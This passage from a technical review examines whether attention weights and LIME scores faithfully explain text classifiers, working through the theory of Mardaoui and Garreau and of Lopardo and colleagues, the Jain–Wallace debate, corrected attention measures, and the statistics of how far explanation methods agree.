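Mardaoui and Garreau also calculated how many copies are enough to bring the scores close to their limit. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest distance from the limit that a user would accept, and let $\eta$ be the accepted risk of exceeding it. For a classifier that returns probabilities, the guarantee holds if the number of copies $n$ satisfies

$$n\;\geq\;2^9\cdot 70^4\cdot d^{\,9}\cdot e^{10/\nu^2}\cdot\frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

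At the default bandwidth of $\nu=0.25$, the exponential factor is $e^{160}$, or about $3\times10^{69}$. For a text with 30 distinct words, a distance of 0.1 and a risk of 5%, the bound requires about $6\times10^{95}$ copies, whereas LIME makes 5,000. Giving all copies equal weight would remove the exponential factor, but the bound would still require about $2\times10^{26}$ copies. Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies the required number of copies by more than 500.

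The number is this large because the proof uses loose bounds at several steps, and their effects compound. The proof uses the tiny weight of an empty copy, $e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$, as a lower bound for every copy, although most copies weigh far more, and this factor appears to the twentieth power by the end of the calculation. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that the dependence on $d$ is also too pessimistic. They sketch an improvement that would reduce the power of $d$ from nine to seven, but could not prove a step it requires.

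The scores converge by the law of large numbers, but the theorem does not establish whether 5,000 copies are enough. The evidence for that comes from the simulations, in which 5,000 copies gave scores close to the predicted values and 50 copies gave scores that varied widely. Accuracy was not visibly worse on a text with a larger vocabulary. However, these simulations used small trees and linear models, and a deep network's outputs may vary less regularly when words are removed.

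Even a perfect estimate of the limit would only show what LIME measures, which can differ from how the classifier uses a word. In the three-word text above, the limit is exactly −0.17 for a word that the classifier ignores, so more copies would bring LIME closer to a misleading value.

### A classifier with one attention layer

Lopardo and colleagues wanted a model in which they could write attention weights and post-hoc scores in terms of the same quantities. Their classifier has one attention layer with $K$ heads, followed by a linear layer. Each head adds up the value vectors $v_t^{(i)}$, weighted by the CLS token's attention weights $\alpha_t^{(i)}$, and the final layer multiplies this sum by a row of numbers $W_\ell^{(i)}$. If $c_t^{(i)}=W_\ell^{(i)}v_t^{(i)}$ stands for the contribution of token $t$ through head $i$, the output is

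$$f(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{t}\alpha_t^{(i)}c_t^{(i)}$$

The classifier outputs a raw score $f(x)$, not a probability, and labels a film review positive if the score is above zero and negative if it is below.

An attention display shows the $\alpha$ values but not the $c$ values. Suppose two heads both give "plot" a weight of 0.30, but its contribution to the output is +1 through the first head and −1 through the second. These contributions cancel, but "plot" may still be one of the darkest words in the display because the average and maximum of its weights are both 0.30.

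The gradient is another post-hoc measure. It records how the output would respond to a tiny change in a token's embedding $e_t$, the vector that enters the attention layer. For a classifier with one head, Lopardo and colleagues' theorem comes to

$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t W_v^{\top}W_\ell^{\top}+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d_k}}\left(c_t-f(x)\right)W_k^{\top}q$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the maps that produce values and keys, and $q$ is the query of CLS. A change in the embedding acts on the output in two ways. It changes the token's value vector, which gives the first term, and it changes the token's share of the attention, which gives the second. A larger share for one token means smaller shares for the rest, so it only matters if the token's contribution $c_t$ differs from the current output.

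Both terms contain $\alpha_t$, so a token with no attention has a gradient of zero. Lopardo and colleagues think this partly explains why gradients and average attention weights tend to correlate, though they warn it may not hold in deeper models. Even with one attention layer, the final layer can give a token with a large attention weight a negative gradient. Each token's gradient is a list of numbers that researchers have to reduce to a single score, and some ways of doing this, such as adding up absolute values, discard the sign.

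### LIME's scores in terms of attention

LIME is harder to analyse than the gradient, because removing words changes many attention weights at once. Lopardo and colleagues assume that LIME replaces each removed word with a placeholder, the token for unknown words. Starting from the large-bandwidth formula, they arrive at

$$\beta_j\approx\frac{3}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\;\sum_{t:\,\text{token }t\text{ is }j}\left(\alpha_t^{(i)}c_t^{(i)}-\alpha_{h,t}^{(i)}c_{h,t}^{(i)}\right)$$

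The first product, the attention weight times the contribution, is the part of the output that comes from the word. The second product is the same quantity for a placeholder at position $t$, where $c_{h,t}$ is the placeholder's contribution and $\alpha_{h,t}$ is the weight it would get if the whole text consisted of placeholders.

Suppose a classifier has one head, and in some text token A has an attention weight of 0.40 and a contribution of 0, and token B has a weight of 0.10 and a contribution of −2. The other tokens share the remaining 0.50 and contribute nothing. Suppose also that the placeholder receives as much attention as the word it replaces and contributes nothing, so the replacement term is zero.

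| Token | Attention weight | Contribution | Weight × contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | −2 | −0.20 |

The classifier's output is −0.20, so it labels the text negative. Only B contributes to this output. An attention display shades A four times as dark as B and does not show that B's effect is negative. LIME gives A a score of zero and B a negative score.

The formula as printed puts B's score at $1.5\times(-0.20)=-0.30$, but LIME would return −0.20. In this example, the output is −0.20 for any copy that contains B and 0 for any copy that doesn't, so a linear regression recovers the coefficient of −0.20 exactly. The extra factor of 3/2 comes from an error in the proof, which treats copies with few and many missing words as equally common among the copies that keep a given word. A copy with few missing words is more likely to have kept it. Mardaoui and Garreau's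 earlier calculation accounts for this, and with their probabilities the factor is 1. The error multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so the comparison with attention still holds.

Lopardo and colleagues describe LIME's scores as approximately an affine transformation of the attention weights, meaning a multiple of the weights plus a constant. This is true for a single token if its contribution stays fixed. But the multiplier is that contribution, which varies between tokens and can be negative, so LIME scores and attention weights can rank tokens differently, as A and B show.

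Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods can extract more useful information than the attention weights alone. The example supports this, but it also shows a remedy that needs less computation than LIME. Anyone who can read this classifier's attention weights can also read the contributions, and multiplying the two gives −0.20 for B after one run of the model instead of 5,000. Some corrected attention measures use a similar idea. The proof is therefore stronger evidence against displaying the weights alone than for using LIME, unless the user has no access to the model's internals. In slides prepared for a talk in January 2025, Lopardo and colleagues are more reserved than in the paper, concluding that the methods are very different and that there is no clear recommended choice.

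### The placeholder and the other tokens

Because of the second product in the formula, LIME scores a word relative to the placeholder. Suppose the classifier has learned to treat unknown words as negative, so the placeholder contributes −1. A neutral word with an attention weight of 0.10 contributes nothing, but replacing it with a placeholder with the same weight lowers the output by 0.10, so LIME gives the word a score of +0.10. A word that is as negative as the placeholder gets a score of zero. Lopardo and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable but conclude that the replacement token needs to be chosen carefully. The attention weights on the original text do not depend on any placeholder.

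The example with A and B also relied on the placeholder receiving the same attention as the word it replaced. If the placeholder receives almost none, the softmax redistributes A's 0.40 among the remaining tokens when LIME replaces A. B's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17, and the output falls from −0.20 to −0.33. A therefore affects the output by taking attention away from a negative word, even though its own contribution is zero. LIME would tend to give A a positive score, and the second term of the gradient theorem includes the same effect. The formula for LIME omits it and gives A a score of zero.

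Lopardo and colleagues justify the omission by assuming that each token receives only a small share of the attention. The classifier pads every text to a fixed length $T_{\max}$ with placeholder tokens, which receive attention like any other token. The theorem assumes that the text is long but fills only a small part of this length, and that no token's softmax score is far above or below the rest. Every attention weight is then of the order of $1/T_{\max}$. In their experiments $T_{\max}$ is 256, so an even share is about 0.004, and a weight of 0.40 is about a hundred times larger. Dividing both weights in the example by 100 would fit the assumption better and leave the comparison unchanged.

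Even under these assumptions, the effect on other tokens may not be negligible. Replacing one word changes the weight of every other token by only the order of $1/T_{\max}^2$, but across $T_{\max}$ tokens these changes can add up to the order of $1/T_{\max}$, as large as the score the formula is meant to give. They cancel if the placeholder receives the same attention as the word, and they are small if the classifier's output is close to zero. In other cases, the formula can leave out a substantial part of LIME's score.

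The paper's error term does not settle this. The preprint of the theorem prints it as

$$\mathcal{O}\left(T_{\max}^{(2-\varepsilon)\vee 3/2}\right)$$

where $\vee$ means the larger of the two numbers and $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, sets the length of the text to $T_{\max}^{\varepsilon}$. With a positive exponent, the permitted error would grow with the window. At $T_{\max}=256$ it would be at least 4,096 times a constant, and the theorem would be empty. The exponent must be a misprint, because the proof in the appendix derives errors of order $T_{\max}^{-3/2}$ and $T_{\max}^{\varepsilon-2}$, which do shrink. However, the appendix derives them for one token position at a time. A word's score collects the errors from all $T_{\max}$ positions, and the proof does not show that their sum stays below the leading term. The talk slides replace the error term with an "approximately equal" sign.

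### Tests of the formula and its limits

Lopardo and colleagues trained their classifier on IMDB film reviews and compared the formula with the output of the LIME package. For one negative review, they report a very good match over five runs. The published version lists 99 tokens but only 71 distinct words for this review, which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, that all tokens differ. The proof needs this assumption because it treats the softmax denominator as nearly constant. If a text repeats one word many times, removing that word changes many terms of the denominator. Lopardo and colleagues conjecture that moderate repetition does no harm.

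Over all 25,000 test reviews, the average error was 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219. The error for a review is the length of the difference between the vector of LIME's scores and the vector of the formula's scores. Its size is hard to judge because the paper does not report the length of LIME's vectors. Spread evenly over 71 words, an error of 0.808 is about 0.10 per word. If most of it fell on one or two words, it would be large compared with the word scores plotted for the example review, which lie roughly between −1.5 and 1. The mistaken factor of 3/2 may account for part of the error. It is also odd that the formula matched the example so well when this factor makes its scores 50% too large. The effects that the formula omits may have offset some of the excess.

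BERT differs considerably from this one-layer classifier. It has skip connections and non-linear steps that the classifier lacks. Its earlier layers also mix the words' vectors, so in the last layer the product of weight and contribution no longer belongs to a single word. Standard BERT code also blocks attention to padding, so only the real tokens share the attention, and removing words from a short text changes the denominator of the softmax a lot. Finally, adding up the scores of separate heads works for the raw output, but users normally apply LIME to a probability, and the softmax that turns raw outputs into probabilities is not linear.

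Other theoretical work suggests that attention weights can be uninformative even in small models that perform well. The slides by Lopardo and colleagues include an example, produced with code by Cui, Behrens and colleagues, in which a one-layer model counts how often each letter appears in a sequence. For the sequence "DATAIAIAIA", the right answer is 5 at every A and 3 at every I. Training can lead to two very different solutions. In one, each A gives about 17% of its attention to each of the five As and very little to the other letters, so the weights show which letters the model counts together. In the other, every position gives about 40% to itself and 6 or 7% to each of the others, regardless of the letters. These weights would look much the same for any sequence, so the counting must happen elsewhere in the model.

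SHAP uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among words. According to Lopardo and colleagues, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved that attention weights are not Shapley values, but that attention flows, which researchers compute from the weights, are Shapley values at least within a layer.

For deeper networks, Lopardo and colleagues report an experiment rather than a theorem. They trained a classifier with six layers and six heads per layer, which reached 82.22% accuracy on IMDB. For one negative review, they compared LIME's scores with the first layer's attention weights, averaged over the heads. The correlation was −0.424. They attribute the minus sign to the negative label, because the words with the most attention tended to push the output down. When they ignored the signs of LIME's scores, the correlation was 0.672, so the attention weights account for about 45% of the variation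 in the size of the scores. The comparison covers only one review, and most attention displays for BERT don't use first-layer weights.

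## Experiments that alter or replace attention weights

Proofs about attention cover only very small models, so most of the evidence on larger classifiers comes from experiments. Researchers shuffle the attention weights, set some to zero or train a network to produce different ones, then check whether the prediction changes. Jain and Wallace started a dispute over such experiments in 2019. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction.

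### Correlations with gradients and leave-one-out scores

Jain and Wallace trained their networks on seven binary classification tasks, using film reviews, news, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries. They also trained networks for question answering and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the networks used an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network. For contrast, Jain and Wallace also trained simpler networks that process each word separately.

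They compared the attention weights with two other word scores. One is the gradient, calculated with the attention weights held fixed. The other is the leave-one-out score, the change in the output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranges below cover the averages for the two labels.

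| Dataset | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on the order of about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Part of the disagreement could be noise, since a long review contains many unimportant words whose order is arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Those two agreed considerably better than either did with attention, except on the inference data. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the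 weaker agreement with attention, because it mixes information from all the words into every hidden state.

They don't treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth. A low τ therefore shows that attention measures something different, but not which ranking is wrong or whether the methods agree on the few most important words.

### Different weights with the same prediction

For the second condition, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times without changing the hidden states. In the review with the phrase "what a waste of time", shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. In the same review, the weights they found shifted the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01.

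"Attention is not Explanation" used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure the difference between two sets of weights. It runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the divergence came close to the maximum with little change in the prediction. The main exception was the positive label in the diabetes data, where changing the attention changed the prediction, probably because a few telltale words identify a diabetic patient.

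This can happen in a recurrent network if the hidden states at "waste" and "was" both encode the tone of the whole review. Suppose each state on its own would give a raw score of about −4.6, which corresponds to an output of 0.01. Any weighted average of the two scores is then also about −4.6, so the classifier's output is the same whichever word gets the attention.

### Removing weights until the label changes

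In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test, examining only whether large attention weights identify the hidden states that matter to the final layer, not whether a hidden state still represents its word. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the final layer. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some classifiers had a final attention layer over words, others over sentences.

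Removing the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, but often not by much. In the recurrent classifiers with attention over sentences, neither removal changed the label for 84 to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, even though these documents typically had ten or fewer sentences. One likely reason is that several sentences each contain enough evidence for the label.

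Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights, starting with the largest, until the predicted label changed. A ranking that identifies the important hidden states should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight needed fewer removals than a random order but more than ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the predicted label's probability responds to a change in each weight. In all 16 models that mixed information between words, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order were at least 1.6 times as numerous as those on which it needed more. Recurrent models with attention over words often kept the same label until a large share of the weights, many of them tiny, had been removed, which a heatmap highlighting a handful of words would not show.

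Attention looks better if one considers only the top-ranked item. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the item with the highest attention weight changed the label more often than removing the item with the highest gradient.

The results also depended on how far the network mixed words before the attention layer. Labels changed much sooner in networks that mixed only neighbouring words, and sooner still in networks with no mixing, where attention ranked the items about as well as gradients or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's explanation for the low correlations. But networks without mixing were less accurate, at 58.2% on Yelp against 62.3% for the recurrent version with attention over words.

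### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the search for alternative weights. A network learns the parameters that produce its attention weights jointly with those of its other layers. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any trained network would produce the new weights. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many different sets of 179 weights can produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide one explanation among several. They proposed four tests and ran them on LSTM classifiers.

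Wiegreffe and Pinter began by retraining the classifiers with all attention weights fixed at the same value. This hardly affected the news classifiers. On AG News, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. It fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes data. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets because a network that doesn't need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. This is a fair criticism of the earlier experiments, but it doesn't help someone with a news classifier, whose heatmaps look as informative as any others.

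Next, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. On SST, the networks produced similar weights, so Jain and Wallace's alternative weights were unusual. On diabetes texts with the negative label, the weights varied widely between networks, so the alternatives are less striking and a heatmap for such a text depends partly on chance.

The third test reused the weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave this network fixed attention weights from various sources and recorded its F1 score:

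| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained alternative | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights can't be arbitrary. This shows that the weights are useful for predicting the label, but not that the LSTM relied on the words with large weights. The LSTM processed the whole text before computing the weights, so the pattern of weights may itself carry information about the label.

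The trained alternative in the last row comes from the fourth test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network, $a$, to copy the predictions of the original network, $b$, while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the two predictions, which for two labels is the difference in probability. The second, scaled by $\lambda$, rewards distance between the two sets of weights. In one such network for IMDB, the attention weights diverged from the original weights by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum of 0.69. Its probabilities differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average, and its F1 score was 0.905, about the same as the original's.

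Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that, for the same change in output, a consistent network can't move its weights as far as Jain and Wallace's separate searches did. The simple network also mostly did poorly when guided by the alternative weights. Its F1 score on IMDB was 0.700, compared with 0.863 with equal weights, although on the anaemia data it did as well as with the original weights.

Two of Jain and Wallace's claims still hold after the reply. Attention agrees only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores in recurrent classifiers, and similar predictions can come with very different attention weights. The second claim arguably has stronger support than before, because there are now trained networks that demonstrate it.

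Their conclusion that attention provides no meaningful explanation doesn't follow from this. The alternative is a different network, so it doesn't show that the original made no use of the words it attended to. Two networks can reach the same prediction from different words, and the attention weights of each can correctly explain its own prediction. Still, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the results should concern anyone who wants attention to provide a single faithful explanation. Developers can also train a model so that its attention weights or its LIME scores hide a feature that it uses.

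### Post-hoc scores and the role of the task

Bastings and Filippova prefer methods that score input words directly, such as gradient and deletion methods. Unlike attention weights, they point out, these methods usually cover the whole path from the word to the output. They also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients enough to make that comparison could use them instead.

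Bastings and Filippova don't think attention's low computational demands justify using it as an explanation. A gradient takes one forward and one backward run of the network, and a single line of code in common software. Leave-one-out takes $n+1$ runs for a text of $n$ words, or 201 for a 200-word review, while LIME takes 5,000 with default settings. They left LIME out of their overview because it requires more computation. Their argument therefore favours post-hoc scores over attention, but gives no reason to choose LIME if the user can compute gradients. They also warn that some of the alternatives are unreliable.

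Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, reviewed the papers that followed and found that whether attention counts as explanation depends on the task. They cite Vashishth and colleagues, who found that when the input is a single text, as in sentiment classification, attention works like a gate that only scales each hidden state. In translation and natural language inference, where the network relates one text to another, altering the learned weights seriously harms performance, and the weights correlate with other measures of importance.

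Most text classifiers take a single text, the less favourable case for attention as an explanation. But the comparison with a gate does not extend to self-attention networks such as BERT, where attention also builds the hidden states. The evidence for attention is also mixed on tasks with two texts. Bibal and colleagues report that Thorne and colleagues applied LIME to an attention-based network for natural language inference and got good explanations that the attention weights could not provide.

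Bibal and colleagues still think attention is worth working on because the network learns the weights anyway. With a faithful way to read them, the user would not need a separate explanation tool.

### Corrected attention measures

Several methods correct the raw weights with other information from the network. The simplest, which *Order in the Court* (2021) credits to Kobayashi and colleagues, uses the size of the vectors that attention adds up. In its basic form, the score of token $j$ for token $i$ is $\alpha_{ij}\lVert v_j\rVert$, the weight times the length of the value vector. A separator token with a weight of 0.40 and a value vector of length 0.1 scores 0.04, while a word with a weight of 0.10 and a vector of length 2 scores 0.20. This removes many misleading dark spots from attention heatmaps, but a length is never negative, so the score can't show whether the word counts for or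 against the label.

Brunner and colleagues, whose work Bibal and colleagues summarise, separate the part of the attention weights that affects a head's output, which they call "effective attention", from the part that doesn't. For example, if two tokens have identical value vectors, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the head's output. Value vectors in the smaller BERT have 64 entries, so for any text of more than 65 tokens there is some way to shift weight between tokens without changing the output.

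Attention rollout averages each layer's attention table $A_l$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the skip connection, and multiplies the results:

$$R=\tilde A_L\cdots\tilde A_2\tilde A_1,\qquad \tilde A_l=\tfrac12(A_l+I)$$

Suppose that, after this averaging, CLS gives a position an attention weight of 0.5 in the last layer, and that position gives "wonderful" a weight of 0.4 in the layer below. Rollout scores this path as 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and adds up all such paths. A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could pass from the word to CLS. The same path can carry at most 0.4, the capacity of its narrowest pipe. Both methods account for mixing across layers, but they use only attention weights, so they ignore the value vectors and give the same scores for every label.

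Combining attention weights with gradients makes the explanation depend on the label. Serrano and Smith multiplied each weight by its gradient, and ranking weights by this product usually required the fewest removals to change the classifier's decision. In the one-layer, single-head classifier that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, the gradient of the raw output with respect to a token's weight is that token's contribution. The product is then the weight times the contribution, which is the main quantity in their formula for LIME's scores. Computing it takes one forward and one backward run.

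Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, changed the classifier itself. Their method learns a number for every word in the vocabulary, which it uses to calculate a score $s_i$ that doesn't depend on the surrounding words. The attention layer then computes $\sum_i \alpha_i s_i h_i$ instead of $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$. This scaling left the classifiers' F1 scores about the same. To test the explanations, Chrysostomou and Aletras removed words from the input in ranked order and recorded the fraction they had to remove before the label changed, averaged over five datasets:

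| Network below the attention layer | Attention | Attention × gradient | Attention × gradient, with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Convolutional (mixes neighbouring words) | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Separate words | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Without scaling, BERT had the worst results, which suggests that the problem seen in recurrent networks also affects transformers. However, these weights come from an extra attention layer on top of BERT, and Chrysostomou and Aletras left BERT's own attention heads to future work.

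Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared their scaled version with leave-one-out and two gradient methods. In 40 of 50 cases, it changed the classifier's label with fewer words removed. For BERT on IMDB with one type of attention, it required removing 7% of the words, against 23% for leave-one-out. But the other methods were applied to classifiers without the scaling. When applied to the scaled classifiers, these methods usually required fewer removals too, so some of the gain may come from scaling making the label easier to change. Scaling also requires training a new classifier, so it can't explain one already in use. Chrysostomou and Aletras did not test LIME because earlier comparisons had found it weaker than leave-one-out and gradient methods.

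### Tests on newer transformers

More recent experiments use decoder models such as Llama, which predict the next token and can classify a text by generating the label as a word. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax. This raised the attention these tokens received by 16 to 24% at a distance of five tokens. Predictions by GPT-2 and a small Llama model showed no effect. A larger Llama model showed preliminary signs of harm, and in a fourth model gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

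Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of the information in their hidden states, not the amount of attention they receive. Their evidence applies only indirectly to heatmaps, since they changed a whole class of tokens at once and did not study classification. They also did not check whether attention had shifted at the longer distances where they found no effect.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases in which a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a given word with cases in which it did not. When the model was most inclined to use the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention of 0.012 if the model obeyed and 0.011 if it failed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. A heatmap of attention averaged over heads and layers would therefore look almost the same whether the model obeyed or failed.

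Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested attention on sentiment classification with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly blank out token vectors with probabilities that depend on the scores each method gives the tokens. Higher values are better on both measures. An earlier form of this test favoured methods that give high scores to many words. On IMDB, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17, and random scores had the higher sufficiency (0.132, compared with 0.052 for attention). Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text.

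With this correction, attention from the last layer beat random scores on IMDB for both models and both measures. Its sufficiency was 0.603 on one model and 0.495 on the other, compared with 0.551 and 0.401 for random scores. On the short sentences of SST2, attention had better sufficiency than random scores but worse comprehensiveness. All four standard gradient methods also had worse comprehensiveness than random scores on SST2, so this result is not specific to attention.

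Huang and Chan's own method multiplies a softened attention weight by the value vector and the gradient. Across five datasets, it had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its average sufficiency was slightly below that of raw attention. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) score tokens without gradients, by how consistently they receive the most attention across layers. They report faithfulness comparable to that of more complex methods, with 22% less memory and 30% less delay.

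## Whether LIME and attention select the same words

Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and leave-one-out scores, but not with LIME. Lai and colleagues did compare attention with LIME, by counting how many of the most important words the two methods share. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, instead correlated the methods' complete word rankings.

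### Overlap among the top words

Lai and colleagues trained an LSTM with attention, BERT, and two older classifiers that are not neural networks: a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up one learned coefficient per word, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The models classified 12,000 Yelp reviews and the film review sentences in SST as positive or negative. They also had to detect the fakes in a mix of 1,200 genuine TripAdvisor reviews and reviews that crowdworkers had made up. BERT was the most accurate on all three tasks, with 95.5% on Yelp.

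Each classifier has built-in word scores. These are the attention weights for the two networks, the coefficients for the SVM, and the average improvement from splitting on a word for XGBoost. Lai and colleagues compared them with LIME, using 1,000 perturbed texts, and with SHAP. They took the $k$ words with the largest scores from each method, ignoring signs, and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two sets:

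$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two methods each pick ten words and five are the same, there are 15 different words and the Jaccard similarity is $J=5/15=0.33$. Two random sets also share some words, so Lai and colleagues drew random sets 100 times as a baseline. Chance overlap is larger in short texts. For a sentence of 20 different words, two random sets of five have an average similarity of about 0.15.

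LIME and attention shared more words than chance for both networks, although for BERT the overlap was much closer to chance on the fake reviews. Lai and colleagues plot the averages without listing the values. In general, the methods overlapped less for the two networks than for the SVM or XGBoost. LIME and SHAP shared especially few words for the LSTM, so low overlap was not unique to attention. Comparing only the top one or two words did not raise the similarity much, so the methods often rank different words as most important. Longer texts usually had less overlap.

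One of the Yelp reviews praises a burrito restaurant. For each classifier, Lai and colleagues print the ten words with the highest built-in scores and LIME's ten:

| Classifier | Words shared by LIME and the built-in scores | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 5 of 10 | 0.33 |
| XGBoost | 9 of 10 | 0.82 |
| LSTM with attention | 5 of 10 | 0.33 |
| BERT | 1 of 10 | 0.05 |

For the LSTM, both methods selected "always", "favorite", "fresh", "ingredients" and "quick". Attention also selected words such as "me" and "prepared", and LIME selected words such as "dinner" and "cause". For BERT, the only shared word was "enough". The review has about 55 different words, so two random sets of ten words would share 1.8 on average, more than the one shared by LIME and BERT's attention.

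### LIME makes different classifiers look alike

Lai and colleagues also compared the words that the same explanation method selects for different classifiers. The SVM and the LSTM always had more top words in common under LIME than under their built-in scores. In the burrito review, the built-in scores of XGBoost and BERT share only "quick", while their LIME lists share "and", "favorite", "fresh" and "to". There are exceptions, such as the LSTM and BERT, which share five attention words in this review but only four LIME words.

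Lai and colleagues say the pattern arises because LIME relies only on outputs, which are often similar for two accurate classifiers. So a developer who sees similar LIME displays for two networks can't conclude that the networks work similarly.

### Correlations between complete rankings

Like Jain and Wallace, Neely and colleagues used Kendall's τ, but they extended the comparison to LIME and to a transformer. Their experiments, first reported in *Order in the Court*, covered an LSTM with attention and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The tasks were sentiment classification (IMDb and SST-2), natural language inference (MNLI and SNLI), and recognising duplicate questions from Quora. For each task they trained three copies of each network and explained 500 test texts per copy. They used raw attention weights for the LSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT.

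The table shows how well LIME agreed with attention and with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual text.

| Dataset | LSTM: LIME and attention | LSTM: LIME and Integrated Gradients | DistilBERT: LIME and attention | DistilBERT: LIME and Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
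| MNLI | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| SNLI | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Quora | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

A τ of 0.13 means that LIME and attention put about 57% of word pairs in the same order.

For the LSTM, attention looks like the outlier. The post-hoc methods had an average correlation of 0.43 with one another and 0.18 with attention. For DistilBERT, the post-hoc methods agreed less with one another (0.11) than with attention (0.17). These averages leave out pairs of methods that share an algorithm. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both approximate Shapley values, had a τ of only 0.04 on SST-2. Rejecting attention for DistilBERT because of its low correlations would mean rejecting the other methods too.

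### How unimportant words lower the correlation

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that this makes it a poor measure of agreement. A made-up example shows the problem. Suppose two methods give these scores to "We saw this brilliant film on Friday":

| Word | LIME | Attention |
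|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| film | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| We | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| saw | 0.004 | 0.058 |
| this | 0.003 | 0.060 |
| on | 0.002 | 0.062 |
| Friday | 0.001 | 0.064 |

Both methods rank "brilliant" first and "film" second. They give the other five words nearly equal scores but happen to rank them in opposite orders. Of the 21 word pairs, 11 are in the same order and 10 are reversed, so τ is 1/21, or about 0.05. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores instead of the ranks, is above 0.99.

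Neely and colleagues found a similar case in SST-2. Nearly all their methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average τ between them was 0.01.

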